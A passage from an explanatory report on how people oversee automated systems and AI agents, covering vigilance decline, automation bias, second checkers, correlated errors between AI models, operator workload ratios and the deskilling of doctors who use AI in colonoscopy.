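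The routine can also lapse for the same reason that monitoring does. Signals are easy to read and drivers seldom get them wrong, so they rarely feel that pointing has saved them from a mistake, and some point without paying attention or stop. *建設現場における「指差呼称」の実態把握と定着手法の思索について* (Hamaguchi, 2024) reports observations of a building site in Osaka from 9:30 a.m. to 3 p.m. Workers did 70 tasks that required pointing and calling, and Hamaguchi did not see them do it once.

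An operator at a screen can still get some use from the method by pointing at the readings in a fixed order and calling out each value. Calling out a number such as "0.5" requires her to look at the reading, whereas she could say "normal" without looking. She also has to know beforehand what the value should be.

### Thirty-six people and a coding agent

Operators find it harder to know what to look for when the machine produces a finished piece of work, such as a program. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its work without checking it carefully. Many checked less when little was at stake, when they were short of time, or when the AI had been doing well. Some did this knowingly, and one called it "a discipline problem". Another said it could happen unnoticed on a busy day.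 A third started checking again only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

The researchers then gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. In each task, the participant asked a coding agent to write one function, and could then read, edit or run the code, or question the agent. The code had to pass automatic checks before the participant could move on. The researchers explained that these checks covered only basic functionality. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks. In another third, it contained a silent defect, which the checks did not catch. In the rest, it failed the checks, and a comment explained what was wrong.

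Participants readily identified the visible failures but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. Self-rated beginners in the programming language fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Knowledge of the work seems to help people supervise an agent, and frequent use of agents does not seem to make up for a lack of it.

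Participants did some checking beyond what the researchers required in 65 of the 71 tasks. The table shows where each attempt ended.

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Added only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect and misread it | 5 |
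| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 29 of the 43 unsuccessful attempts, the participant never tested anything specific to the task, so more checks of the same kind would not have helped. The success rate rose from 28% in the first round of three tasks to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions performed. The share who did extra checking stayed at about 91%, but participants had become better at choosing tests and reading the results.

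The 39% is specific to these six defects, since success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes, so people may take more care over their own work. But a third of the code was silently wrong, and after the first round everyone knew that code could pass the checks and still be wrong. People might do worse in a job where the agent is nearly always right.

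### A change that passes its tests

One of the tasks shows what a better check looks like. The agent had to write a function that calculates what each club member owes by adding approved charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges. The agent's code also ignored refunds, but it passed the automatic checks.

Suppose a reviewer receives this change. She runs the supplied example, and it works. She asks the agent to check its code, and it reports no problem. She then sensibly tests a cancelled charge, and that works too. The amounts here are invented, but the defect is real.

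| Test | Correct total | Faulty code's total |
|---|---|---|
| Charges of £30 and £20, both approved | £50 | £50 |
| £40 approved, £25 cancelled | £40 | £40 |
| £40 approved, £40 refunded | £0 | £40 |

Only the refund test can expose the fault, because faulty code gives the same answers as correct code in the other tests. Suppose the change has a one-in-three chance of being faulty. If faulty code would pass a test as easily as correct code, a pass leaves the chance at one in three, however often she repeats the test. If only a fifth of faulty versions would pass the refund test, a pass lowers the chance to one in eleven.

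The reviewer can find such tests by reading the requirements before she reads the code. For each requirement, she writes down an input and the expected answer before running the code. This also means she has her own answer before she accepts the machine's. If she has written "£0" and the screen shows £40, it will be hard for her to misread the result, as participants did in five of the tasks. Asking the agent to write the tests is quicker, but an agent that gets refunds wrong in the code may make the same mistake in the tests.

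The refund defect was the easiest of the six, and nine of the 12 participants fixed it. Only one fixed the hardest, which was in a function that merged overlapping classes in the same room. The function also merged a class that ended at ten with one that began at ten. The instructions for the billing task mention refunds by name, which may have prompted people to test them. Fewer people think of testing the exact moment when one class ends and the next begins. A skilled reviewer knows to check such cases, and a beginner who doesn't can't make up for it by concentrating.

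A reviewer who can't think of any test that would expose a mistake should say so and pass the work to someone who can. She may be tempted to let the AI decide instead. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 448 developers at Microsoft about how much independence they would give AI. Developers were less willing to let AI act on their behalf when they felt accountable for a task, but more willing to let it make the decisions when the task took more mental effort. Demanding tasks are probably also the hardest to check, so people may give AI the most independence on work they can't supervise well.

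### Whether operators can tell when they are slipping

Operators can fulfil the duty to speak up about failing attention only if they notice it. Dissanayake and colleagues asked participants after each task how confident they were, on a scale of one to five, that their solution met all the requirements. Participants answered four or five in 34 (79%) of the 43 tasks where they had failed to fix a silent defect. Their average confidence on the silent-defect tasks hardly changed after they saw their first-round results, going from 4.17 in the first round to 4.09 in the second.

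If a company had relied on self-monitoring and sent work to a second reviewer only when the first reported a confidence of three or less, it would have sent on nine of those 43 faulty solutions and released the other 34. Confidence is therefore a poor safeguard, because most people who need help don't know they need it.

Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions worked somewhat better. Their ratings averaged 4.14 when they had caught the defect and 3.49 when they had missed it. Of the sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed another, ten rated their checking higher for the one they caught. But participants gave these ratings after the task, so finding a defect may itself have made them feel thorough. The ratings were also informative mainly when compared with a person's own usual rating, since some people rate themselves highly whatever they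 do. It would probably be better to ask the operator which test she ran that the machine could have failed, because she would have to name a test rather than report a feeling.

The operator also can't count on a recent failure to keep her alert. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in one of 11. A single success may have been enough to undo the effect of the failure, but only six people were in the second situation, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

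Operators can observe some warning signs more reliably than they can judge their own alertness. An operator knows how long she has been on shift, whether she slept, and whether she can remember the last three requests she approved. She can decide in advance to stop and ask for relief if she has worked too long, hasn't slept, or can't remember those requests, so that she doesn't have to decide when her judgement is worst. She should report a missed check even when it caused no harm, because harmless lapses are far more common than harmful ones and managers can use the reports to see which checks people are skipping. Whether she reports it will depend on how the last person who reported one was treated.

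### Failures that remain the operator's own

The operator remains responsible when she knowingly breaks a rule, such as a ban on using a phone in a moving test car. She is also responsible if she records a check she didn't make or hides a second job that leaves her too tired to drive. The interviewee who spoke of a discipline problem was describing a milder lapse of the same kind. All of these are choices, even if better displays might make them less tempting.

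A reviewer who tests the likely risks and misses an unusual one has broken no rule, though she may need more training or easier work. Cases between an honest mistake and a broken rule are harder to judge. Someone who approves a change without reading it at the end of a long day has chosen to approve it. But if her manager expects 200 approvals a day, she cannot read them all, and her own duty is to tell the manager that.

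Looking away is not always a fault either. Another person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed scrolled through YouTube while Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, worked in the background. This does no harm if the programmer reviews the code properly before anyone uses it. In Tempe the car was already moving, so Vasquez could not make up later for having looked away.

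## Adding a second person: when cross-checking helps and when it fails

After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second person back in each test car. Many organisations rely on the same precaution. Airliners carry two pilots, two radiologists read each mammogram in many screening programmes, and two nurses may each work out the same drug dose. A second checker can keep one person's lapse from deciding the outcome, but only if she tends to catch what the first one misses and both keep checking about as carefully as they would alone.

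### The arithmetic of two checkers

Suppose an operator misses 20% of a machine's failures. If a second operator also misses 20%, and the two fail independently, both will miss 20% of 20%, or 4%.

People in the same job rarely fail independently. Operators in one control room read the same gauges, have the same training and get tired at the same hour of the night. Backup machinery can also fail together. The DC-10 airliner had three hydraulic systems so that losing one would not disable its controls, but in July 1989 fragments from an exploding engine cut all three on a United Airlines flight.

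A simple formula allows for shared causes:

joint miss rate = c + (1 − c)q²

Here c is the chance of a lapse that affects both people at once, and q is each person's chance of missing the failure when there is no shared lapse. The table applies the formula to four arrangements. In the last two, half of each person's misses come from shared causes.

| Arrangement | Each person misses | c | q | Nobody catches |
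|---|---|---|---|---|
| One careful person | 20% | – | – | 20% |
| Two people who fail independently | 20% | 0% | 20% | 4% |
| Two people, half of misses shared | 20% | 10% | 11% | 11% |
| Same, but each relaxes because the other is there | 30% | 15% | 18% | 18% |

The last pair costs twice as much as one careful person and does little better. Shared causes raise the miss rate here more than relaxing does, because two people who each relaxed enough to miss 30% but still failed independently would both miss only 9%. However many people the organisation adds, the joint miss rate can't fall below c.

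Larger crews can do worse than one person. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey) cites a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan in which each added person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. In that calculation, crews of two or three still do better than a single person, but crews above a certain size do not. For example, if one person catches 90% of failures and each added person lowers everyone's rate by 15 percentage points, two or three people together catch about 94%, but five catch 83%.

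A second checker also causes more false alarms. If either person can stop the process, and each wrongly stops it 5% of the time, together they will wrongly stop it nearly 10% of the time.

### Two people watching the same machine

Diffusion of responsibility is a drop in each person's effort because someone else is also checking. Psychologists who measure the effort usually call it social loafing. Someone who has other work may sensibly do that instead, and is not necessarily lazy, because a second look at the same reading will usually add nothing if one diligent person can catch every failure. The drop also doesn't always happen, since people sometimes do simple, familiar tasks better in company.

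*Automation bias and errors* (2000), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, tested whether crews resist automation bias better than individuals do. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives a fuller account. On a flight simulation, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed six times to announce an event that needed a response, and six times it gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted. The students knew that the gauges were always right.

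On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six silent events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. A second crew member did not significantly change either figure. If the members of each pair had missed events independently at that rate, pairs would have missed only about 0.6 of the silent events, a drop that a sample of 48 pairs should have revealed.

However, the experiment gave the second person little chance to help. The co-pilot had to solve 75 multiplication problems as well as watch the instruments. Only the pilot could press the buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed something had to tell the pilot. Skitka did not record how often each person looked at the gauges, so nobody can tell whether the co-pilots loafed or were busy with the problems.

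Training helped slightly more than adding a second person did. Students who had learned about both kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training, but they missed just as many events that the automation failed to report. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor displaying the word "Verify" beside each one had a significant effect.

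In a study by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 36 participants ran a simulated chemical plant with two manual tasks and one automated process, whose decisions they could verify by opening two readings. Out of 144 decisions, people working alone fully checked 112 on average, and people who shared the monitoring with a partner checked 85 each. At least one member of a pair checked 125, which was not significantly more than the 112 checked by people working alone. If both partners had checked as often as people working alone and chosen independently what to check, at least one of them would have checked about 137.

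The pairs' advantage was clearest in the first eight minutes. After that, people working alone checked slightly more and people with partners slightly less. The study was small enough that it could have missed a modest benefit. Because the automation never failed, the study measured how much people checked but not which failures they would have caught.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) also measured how many failures people found, in two experiments. People who shared the monitoring found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and two partners together found no more than one person working alone. This loss disappeared when people expected feedback on their individual performance. Reduced effort by each partner could be enough to explain the result. If a person working alone catches 80% of failures, a 25% reduction leaves her catching 60%. Two people who each catch 60%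 would together catch only 84%, even if their misses were independent, which is little more than the 80% one person catches alone.

### Checking one after the other

A second check can also follow the first, as when an inspector checks parts that a machine has already examined. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students spend about 90 minutes searching images of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone. Others received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected first, with red marks around the defects. The marks were perfect for three-quarters of the session, and then the robot left five defects unmarked.

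On average, people working alone found 4.23 of those five defects, missing about 15%, while people working after the robot found 3.30, missing about 34%. Yet both groups uncovered about as much of each board, spent about as long on it, and said they had tried hard. The researchers suspect that the second group looked at the defects without taking them in. If so, a manager who timed the inspections would not have noticed the problem. The inspectors had no other task competing for their attention, so the usual explanation for complacency doesn't fully account for this result.

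The person and the robot still did much better together than the person alone. An average of 1.7 defects out of 96 got past both, while people working alone missed about a fifth of all defects. If the inspectors had stayed as attentive as those working alone, only about 0.8 would have got past, so the lost attention roughly doubled the number of missed defects. That matters if the boards go into aircraft, but it is no reason to remove the inspector or the robot.

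Other experiments found more benefit from adding a second person. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, asked people to find rare letters hidden in images made to resemble mammograms. When the second inspector could not see the first one's marks, pairs found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for people working alone. Two independent inspectors who each found 40% would together find about 64%, so the pairs showed no sign of loafing.

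In a second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks from a colleague who seemed excellent. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors. When the marks stopped in the last quarter, pairs still found 67% of the targets, while people working alone found 36%.

Workload may explain why these pairs did better than those in the chemical plant. In an earlier study that Cymek summarises, second checkers had two other tasks. They cut their checking sharply if they could see the first checker's verdict, but not if it was hidden. Even then, pairs caught more than individuals.

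Practising radiologists gained less from a second reading. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists read mammograms that an AI or one of five colleagues had already marked. The first readers missed the cancer in 52 of 368 readings of breasts that had one. The second readers caught 20 of these but dismissed 13 cancers that the first reader had marked, so the number missed fell only from 52 to 45. Two independent readers with the first readers' miss rate would both have missed about seven. Some cancers are probably hard for everyone to see, and a second reader helps little with those.

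The rule for combining the two opinions also mattered. The second reader had the final say. If a mark from either reader had been enough to recall the woman, 32 cancers would have been missed instead of 45, but readings that wrongly flagged a healthy breast would have risen from 256 to 449. The sample contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does, so the readers may have behaved differently from usual.

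### Keeping the two checks separate

Airlines give the two pilots on a flight different jobs. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring watches the instruments and the other pilot, and speaks up when the flight departs from the plan. One purpose of this division is to keep both pilots from becoming absorbed in the same problem, as the Eastern Air Lines crew near Miami did with a landing-gear light.

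Standard callouts support this division. One pilot says a fixed phrase at a fixed moment, such as when the aircraft is 1,000 feet from the altitude where it should level off, and the other has to answer. A missing answer is then a warning, whereas silence without a callout can mean either that all is well or that nobody looked. If the pilot flying doesn't respond to repeated challenges, many airlines instruct the pilot monitoring to take control. These procedures address the possibility, which the arithmetic leaves out, that a checker who notices a failure may not say so or may say so without effect.

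The evidence that talking helps is mostly indirect. *Human Error and Group Work*, a lecture by Chris Johnson, reports that captains whose crews made fewer errors voiced more plans and asked for more information. But good captains may both talk more and have crews that make fewer errors, without the talking preventing errors. Skitka's pairs also had separate roles and gained nothing from them. Separate roles probably help only if the person monitoring has time to do it, so an airline should not give the pilot monitoring paperwork or radio calls when the aircraft is close to the ground or changing altitude.

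Nuclear plants use two kinds of second check. In a peer check, a colleague confirms that the operator has her hand on the right switch before she moves it. In an independent verification, a second person goes alone to a valve after it has been operated and checks its position. A peer check can prevent a mistake, but both people may misread the same label. Independent verification makes that less likely, but it comes too late to prevent the mistake, so it suits mistakes that take a while to do harm.

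Joe, O'Hara and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying Requirements for Effective Human-Automation Teamwork*, reviewed research on control-room crews and found that habit, assumptions and complacency lead people to lose track of what their colleagues are doing, and that people sometimes skip the peer check or the verification altogether. A second check is another routine task that nearly always finds nothing wrong, so someone has to make sure that people still do it.

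Hiding the first verdict from the second reviewer is often the easiest way to keep two checks independent. A company that reviews software changes could show the second reviewer the code, but withhold the first reviewer's comments until she has submitted her own. This takes more of her time, because she can't go straight to the lines the first reviewer questioned, and it may also produce more false alarms. Cymek cites an earlier mammography study in which hiding the first reading led to slightly more cancers being found, but also to more false alarms.

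If the second person has to see the first verdict, she should at least know where it came from. Sossavi and colleagues told radiologists in half of the cases whether the first reader was a person or an AI. Knowing this raised the share of first-reader errors the radiologists corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%. They were also about twice as likely to overturn an AI's wrong reading as a colleague's, mostly by removing the AI's false alarms.

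### Using a second AI as the other checker

An AI checker doesn't get tired or relax because someone else is on duty. The main worry is that it will make the same mistakes as whatever it is checking. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied this with 15 AI models that judged whether fixed claims were true. If two checkers have error rates p₁ and p₂ on false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both accept a false claim is

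p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the independent case, and the second is what shared errors add. The formula also applies to people. For the two operators who each missed 20% of failures, half of them from shared causes, ρ was about 0.44.

Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing a checker from a different family of models hardly changed how often both models were fooled, although it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. Pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and pairs from different families 8.9%. The researchers read these judgements from the models' internal activity. When they used a second method of doing so, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. When they used the models' written answers instead, pairs did worse overall, jointly accepting 13.3% of false claims.

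The formula shows why accuracy can matter more than variety. Take two checkers that are each wrong 10% of the time, with a correlation of 0.36. Both will be wrong at once 4.2% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that to 3.3%, while halving one checker's error rate instead reduces it to 2.9%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, so the two goals conflict to some extent. It also found that models from the same developer tend to share more errors.

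Taking a vote among many models doesn't solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. When models disagree, a company would probably do better to have a person check the answer than to let the majority decide.

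Agreement is harder to interpret, but one partial test works without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked both models to judge a claim and, separately, its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. The test can't detect when both models consistently accept only the false claim, so passing it is weak evidence that the models are right.

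Pairing an AI with a person looks more promising, because their errors seem to differ more. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a substantial but incomplete overlap between the cancers that people and an AI found. But a person and the AI together missed 40 cancers that two people had found.

An organisation can also waste the extra detections a second reader provides. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second human reader with an AI in the records of 45,602 British women. Among women whose cancer was found between screening rounds, a person and the AI flagged 32%, while two people flagged 15%. Two further human readers made the final decision when the first two disagreed, and at one of the two centres whenever either reader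 flagged a woman. After that step, the figures fell to 9% and 6%.

Overall, the human-and-AI arrangement was about as accurate as two people and needed 46% fewer human readings. But the final readers overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. They had some reason to doubt the AI, because it had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases with a recorded tumour location. A second checker who finds different things is useful only if whoever settles disagreements can tell when the checker is right. For an AI, that probably means showing the evidence for each warning and recording the outcomes of dismissed warnings.

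### Deciding whether to add a person

An organisation can work out what a second person would add before it hires one.

1. List the failures that the current operator missed or caught late, with the cause of each.
2. Cross out those that a second person would have missed for the same reason. If that removes most of them, change the design, or give the checker a different source of evidence.
3. If most of the rest happened while the operator was busy, split the task. The second person should take over the competing work and leave the operator to watch.
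4. If most were ordinary lapses, and there is time for two looks, add a checker. She should reach her verdict before she sees the first one, and everyone should know in advance what happens when the two differ.
5. Compare the joint miss rate with the old one after a few months, and end the arrangement if it hasn't improved.

At the water company's treatment works, the chlorine controller drifts about 18 times a year. Suppose the operators caught six of last year's faults late. In three cases, the operator was dealing with pump alarms. In two, the chemical for testing the water sample had expired and gave a normal result. In the last, the operator forgot to check.

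A second operator on the same shift would have used the same bottle, so she could not have caught the two false results. She would probably have caught the forgotten check, and perhaps some of the other three if the pump alarms had not distracted her too. Having the shift supervisor handle the alarms during each check would prevent those three, and a fresh bottle would prevent the two false results. The operations manager would then have one late catch a year to weigh against the cost of a second operator on every shift.

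## Staffing, shifts and practice: what leaders must schedule

Besides adding a second operator, a manager can use the roster to set how long each person watches without a break, how many machines she supervises at once, and whether she ever does the work without the machine's help. An operator can ask for changes to any of these, but she usually can't make them herself.

### How long one person can watch

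In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began investigating why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He built a laboratory version of their job, in which volunteers watched a hand move around a blank dial in regular steps and had to report its occasional double jumps. Over a two-hour watch, detection fell steeply in the first half-hour and more slowly after that. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes this result, which later researchers have repeated many times. In many later studies the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

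Mackworth also found that a half-hour break, a telephone call during the watch, or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, according to *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research (Klein and Feltmate, 2025). Urging people to be especially attentive, as a manager does when reminding the night shift to stay sharp, had no effect. Shorter pauses can also help. In another early experiment from the review, people who had a 30-second interruption every five minutes kept up their detection much better than people who had none.

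Suppose an operator detects 85% of faults in her first half-hour, then 75%, 73% and 71% in the next three. These figures are invented, but they roughly follow the pattern Mackworth found. Over the two-hour watch, she misses 24% of faults. If two operators alternate every half-hour and recover fully in between, they miss 15%. Alternating takes twice as many people, so it is affordable mainly when the person away from the screen has other useful work to do.

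That work should not be more watching. In *Rest is best* (Helton and Russell, 2015), 266 students watched for small ovals that appeared slightly further from the centre of a screen than usual. After about two minutes, some rested for another two minutes, some switched to watching for a rare letter, and the others carried on. The students who rested became slightly better at telling targets from other ovals. Those who switched became worse by about as much as those who carried on, although the switchers' reactions slowed less. A roster that moves an operator from one bank of screens to another may therefore vary her work without giving her much recovery.

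Helton and Russell also showed the resting students how much of their break was left. They suggest that breaks failed in some other experiments because people didn't know when the break would end and had to keep watching for it. An operator who spends her break listening for an alarm probably has the same problem. But the students' task was so demanding that performance fell within five minutes, so the experiment doesn't show how long a break should be after an ordinary half-hour at a control desk.

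Researchers still disagree about what changes during a watch. People may become worse at seeing the signal, or more reluctant to report one they are unsure of, or they may look away or think about something else. Reluctance and inattention would both reduce false alarms as well as correct detections. A manager who sees false alarms fall towards the end of a shift should therefore not assume her operators have become more accurate.

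The decline does not happen in every job. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study of mammogram reading in which readers' ability to detect signs of cancer did not fall over time, and they note that individuals rarely follow the smooth curve seen in group averages. The type of work also matters. They contrast driving on a long, empty road, where the driver seldom has to respond to anything, with driving through a city at rush hour. Uber's later rule of a break after two hours at the wheel may be reasonable in the city, but on the empty road it would allow the whole of Mackworth's decline to happen before the break.

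A manager without data could start with half-hour watches for screens where little happens, and compare how quickly operators respond in the first and last ten minutes. If the response times don't differ, she can try longer watches. Breaks are unlikely to solve the whole problem, because participants in the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues missed failures mainly when they had other tasks to do, however recently they had rested.

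### How many machines one person can supervise

The share of an operator's time that her machines take up is called her utilisation:

utilisation = number of systems × interventions per hour × minutes per intervention ÷ 60

Suppose a driverless car asks a remote operator for help once every four hours, perhaps because a delivery van is blocking the lane, and each request takes three minutes on average. An operator with 40 cars has a utilisation of 40 × 0.25 × 3 ÷ 60, or 50%. Giving her another 40 cars would cause long delays, even though she is busy only half the time, because some requests would arrive while she was still handling others.

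The table shows what happens if requests arrive at random, their lengths vary randomly around three minutes, and a car that is already waiting doesn't send another request. All the inputs are invented.

| Cars per operator | Utilisation from the formula | Requests that arrive while she is busy | Average wait before she answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 23% | 1 minute |
| 40 | 50% | 48% | 3 minutes |
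| 60 | 75% | 71% | 7 minutes |
| 80 | 100% | 91% | 19 minutes |

Going from 40 cars to 80 doubles the operator's work but makes each car wait about seven times as long for help. Whether a wait is acceptable depends on where the car has stopped. A three-minute wait is a nuisance in a car park but could kill someone on a level crossing. If a car might need help within seconds, a shared operator is the wrong safeguard at any of these ratios, and the car has to get itself to a safe place first.

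Requests are also not always independent. If a power cut puts out the traffic lights in one district, ten cars may need help in the same minute. An operator who takes three minutes over each will reach the last one after 27 minutes, even though her utilisation for the day hardly changes. A manager should work out the worst plausible cluster of requests as well as the average, and decide who will help when one occurs.

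Too little work can also be a problem. Hemmerich and colleagues describe an experiment in which detection declined markedly when mental load was low or high, but not when it was moderate. Although this pattern does not appear in every experiment, it is a reason to be cautious about giving an operator so few machines that she has nothing to do for an hour and then expecting a quick response.

The same formula applies to people who run several AI agents, except that they have to count the time they spend checking work that nobody flagged. A car signals when it needs help, but an agent may finish a piece of work without detecting that it is wrong. If each agent finishes something every half-hour and a proper review takes ten minutes, reviewing the work of four agents would take 4 × 2 × 10 ÷ 60, or 133%, of the operator's time, and reviewing the work of two would take 67%.

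Mitchell and colleagues point out that a reviewer must also keep track of each agent's goals, its current state and what it has already done. If she needs two minutes to catch up each time she switches agents, two agents take up 80% of her time and three take up 120%.

Most agents, unlike a car in traffic, can wait, so the harm from overload is easy to miss. An operator with four agents can keep them all busy by cutting each review from ten minutes to five, which lowers her utilisation to a comfortable 67%, excluding switching time. She produces twice as much as she would running two agents with proper reviews, and her manager sees no queue. The manager should measure how long a proper review takes when nobody is in a hurry, and use that figure in the formula instead of the average from a busy week.

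For long-running or high-stakes work, Mitchell and colleagues suggest splitting the oversight into shifts, so that no one has to stay attentive throughout. Each shift change needs time for a handover, because the new person hasn't seen what the agents did earlier. If she takes over four agents and needs ten minutes to understand each, the shifts should overlap by 40 minutes.

### Whether using AI weakens unaided skill

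In a survey of US health-care workers, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians said they were worried that AI would weaken their skills (Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*). Hospitals are adding safeguards to preserve doctors' independent judgement, according to *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026). The best-known evidence that the worry is justified comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove growths that could become cancer.

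*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The AI marked possible growths on the doctor's screen, and the centres used it only on randomly chosen dates. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to the system.

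Before AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648. The difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience.

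Several other explanations are possible. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each examination took. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review of the study, Zhou (2025) considers this missing information important and doubts that statistical adjustment removed all the differences between the two groups of patients. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds the season as a possible cause.

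The result also depends heavily on a few doctors. If detection had stayed at its old level, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients in the second period. The five women among the 19 doctors account for about two-thirds of that shortfall. Their rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. The women's rate may have fallen partly because it started unusually high, since such rates often drop by themselves.

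Another figure makes the workload explanation more plausible. With AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before they had AI. This difference could be chance, but if AI helps and only unaided skill had declined, the assisted rate should probably have been higher than before. Something may have lowered detection both with and without AI. The cause could be a general loss of attention brought on by AI, a heavier workload or a different mix of patients.

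A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill from using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

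| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same. The inexperienced doctors were learning their job during the trial, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

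Pedersen and colleagues suggest one way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The effect in Poland, if real, may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI altogether. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls the evidence so far inconsistent, which seems fair.

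A temporary effect would still matter to managers, because most workplaces that adopt AI will keep it. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their procedures without AI after its introduction, far more unaided work than most rosters would provide, and their detection still fell. Doctors with decades of experience also seem unlikely to forget within three months how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. If so, scheduling more unaided work won't help much. Doctors also need to find out what they missed, which the Polish doctors had no obvious way to do on days without AI.

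### Choosing what to practise, and how often

Nobody can practise everything, and some skills do become unnecessary. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen to twenty years later, he says, they no longer need to, because surgeons can handle many of those complications without open surgery. But a hospital that had stopped teaching open surgery at the start would have put patients at risk for years before the alternatives were good enough.

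A manager should keep staff practising a skill if they may need it when the machine fails and would not have time to relearn it. At the treatment works, operators need to be able to set the chlorine dose by hand, since they may have only two hours to act. They probably don't need to practise the calculations that the company's planning software does once a year, because they could take a week over those if the software broke.

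To choose how often operators should practice, the manager can test them on a simulator after different lengths of time without manual dosing. In a hypothetical example, all the operators pass after four weeks, 90% after eight, and 60% after twelve. With eight operators and one-hour sessions, practice takes a total of 104 hours a year if held every four weeks and 52 if held every eight.

If operators have to take over twice a year, the eight-week interval would lead to at most about one failed takeover every five years. The shorter interval would prevent it but require 260 extra hours over that period. Those hours are worthwhile if a failed takeover sends bad water to customers, but not if it only wastes some chlorine. The manager also has to retest the operators from time to time. People who learned to dose by hand before the company bought the controller may keep the skill longer than people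 who have only ever watched it.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular unaided work for people who oversee AI agents, partly so that an organisation keeps someone who understands the work well enough to check it. They also suggest rotating people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. In a team of programmers, each person might write one small feature a week without an agent and have a colleague review it. If the feature takes six hours by hand and two with an agent, each programmer gives up four hours a week, about a tenth of her time. That is a lot to ask if she only needs to keep the skill of reading code, which she might practise in an hour by looking for known faults.

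### The risk to patients and passengers

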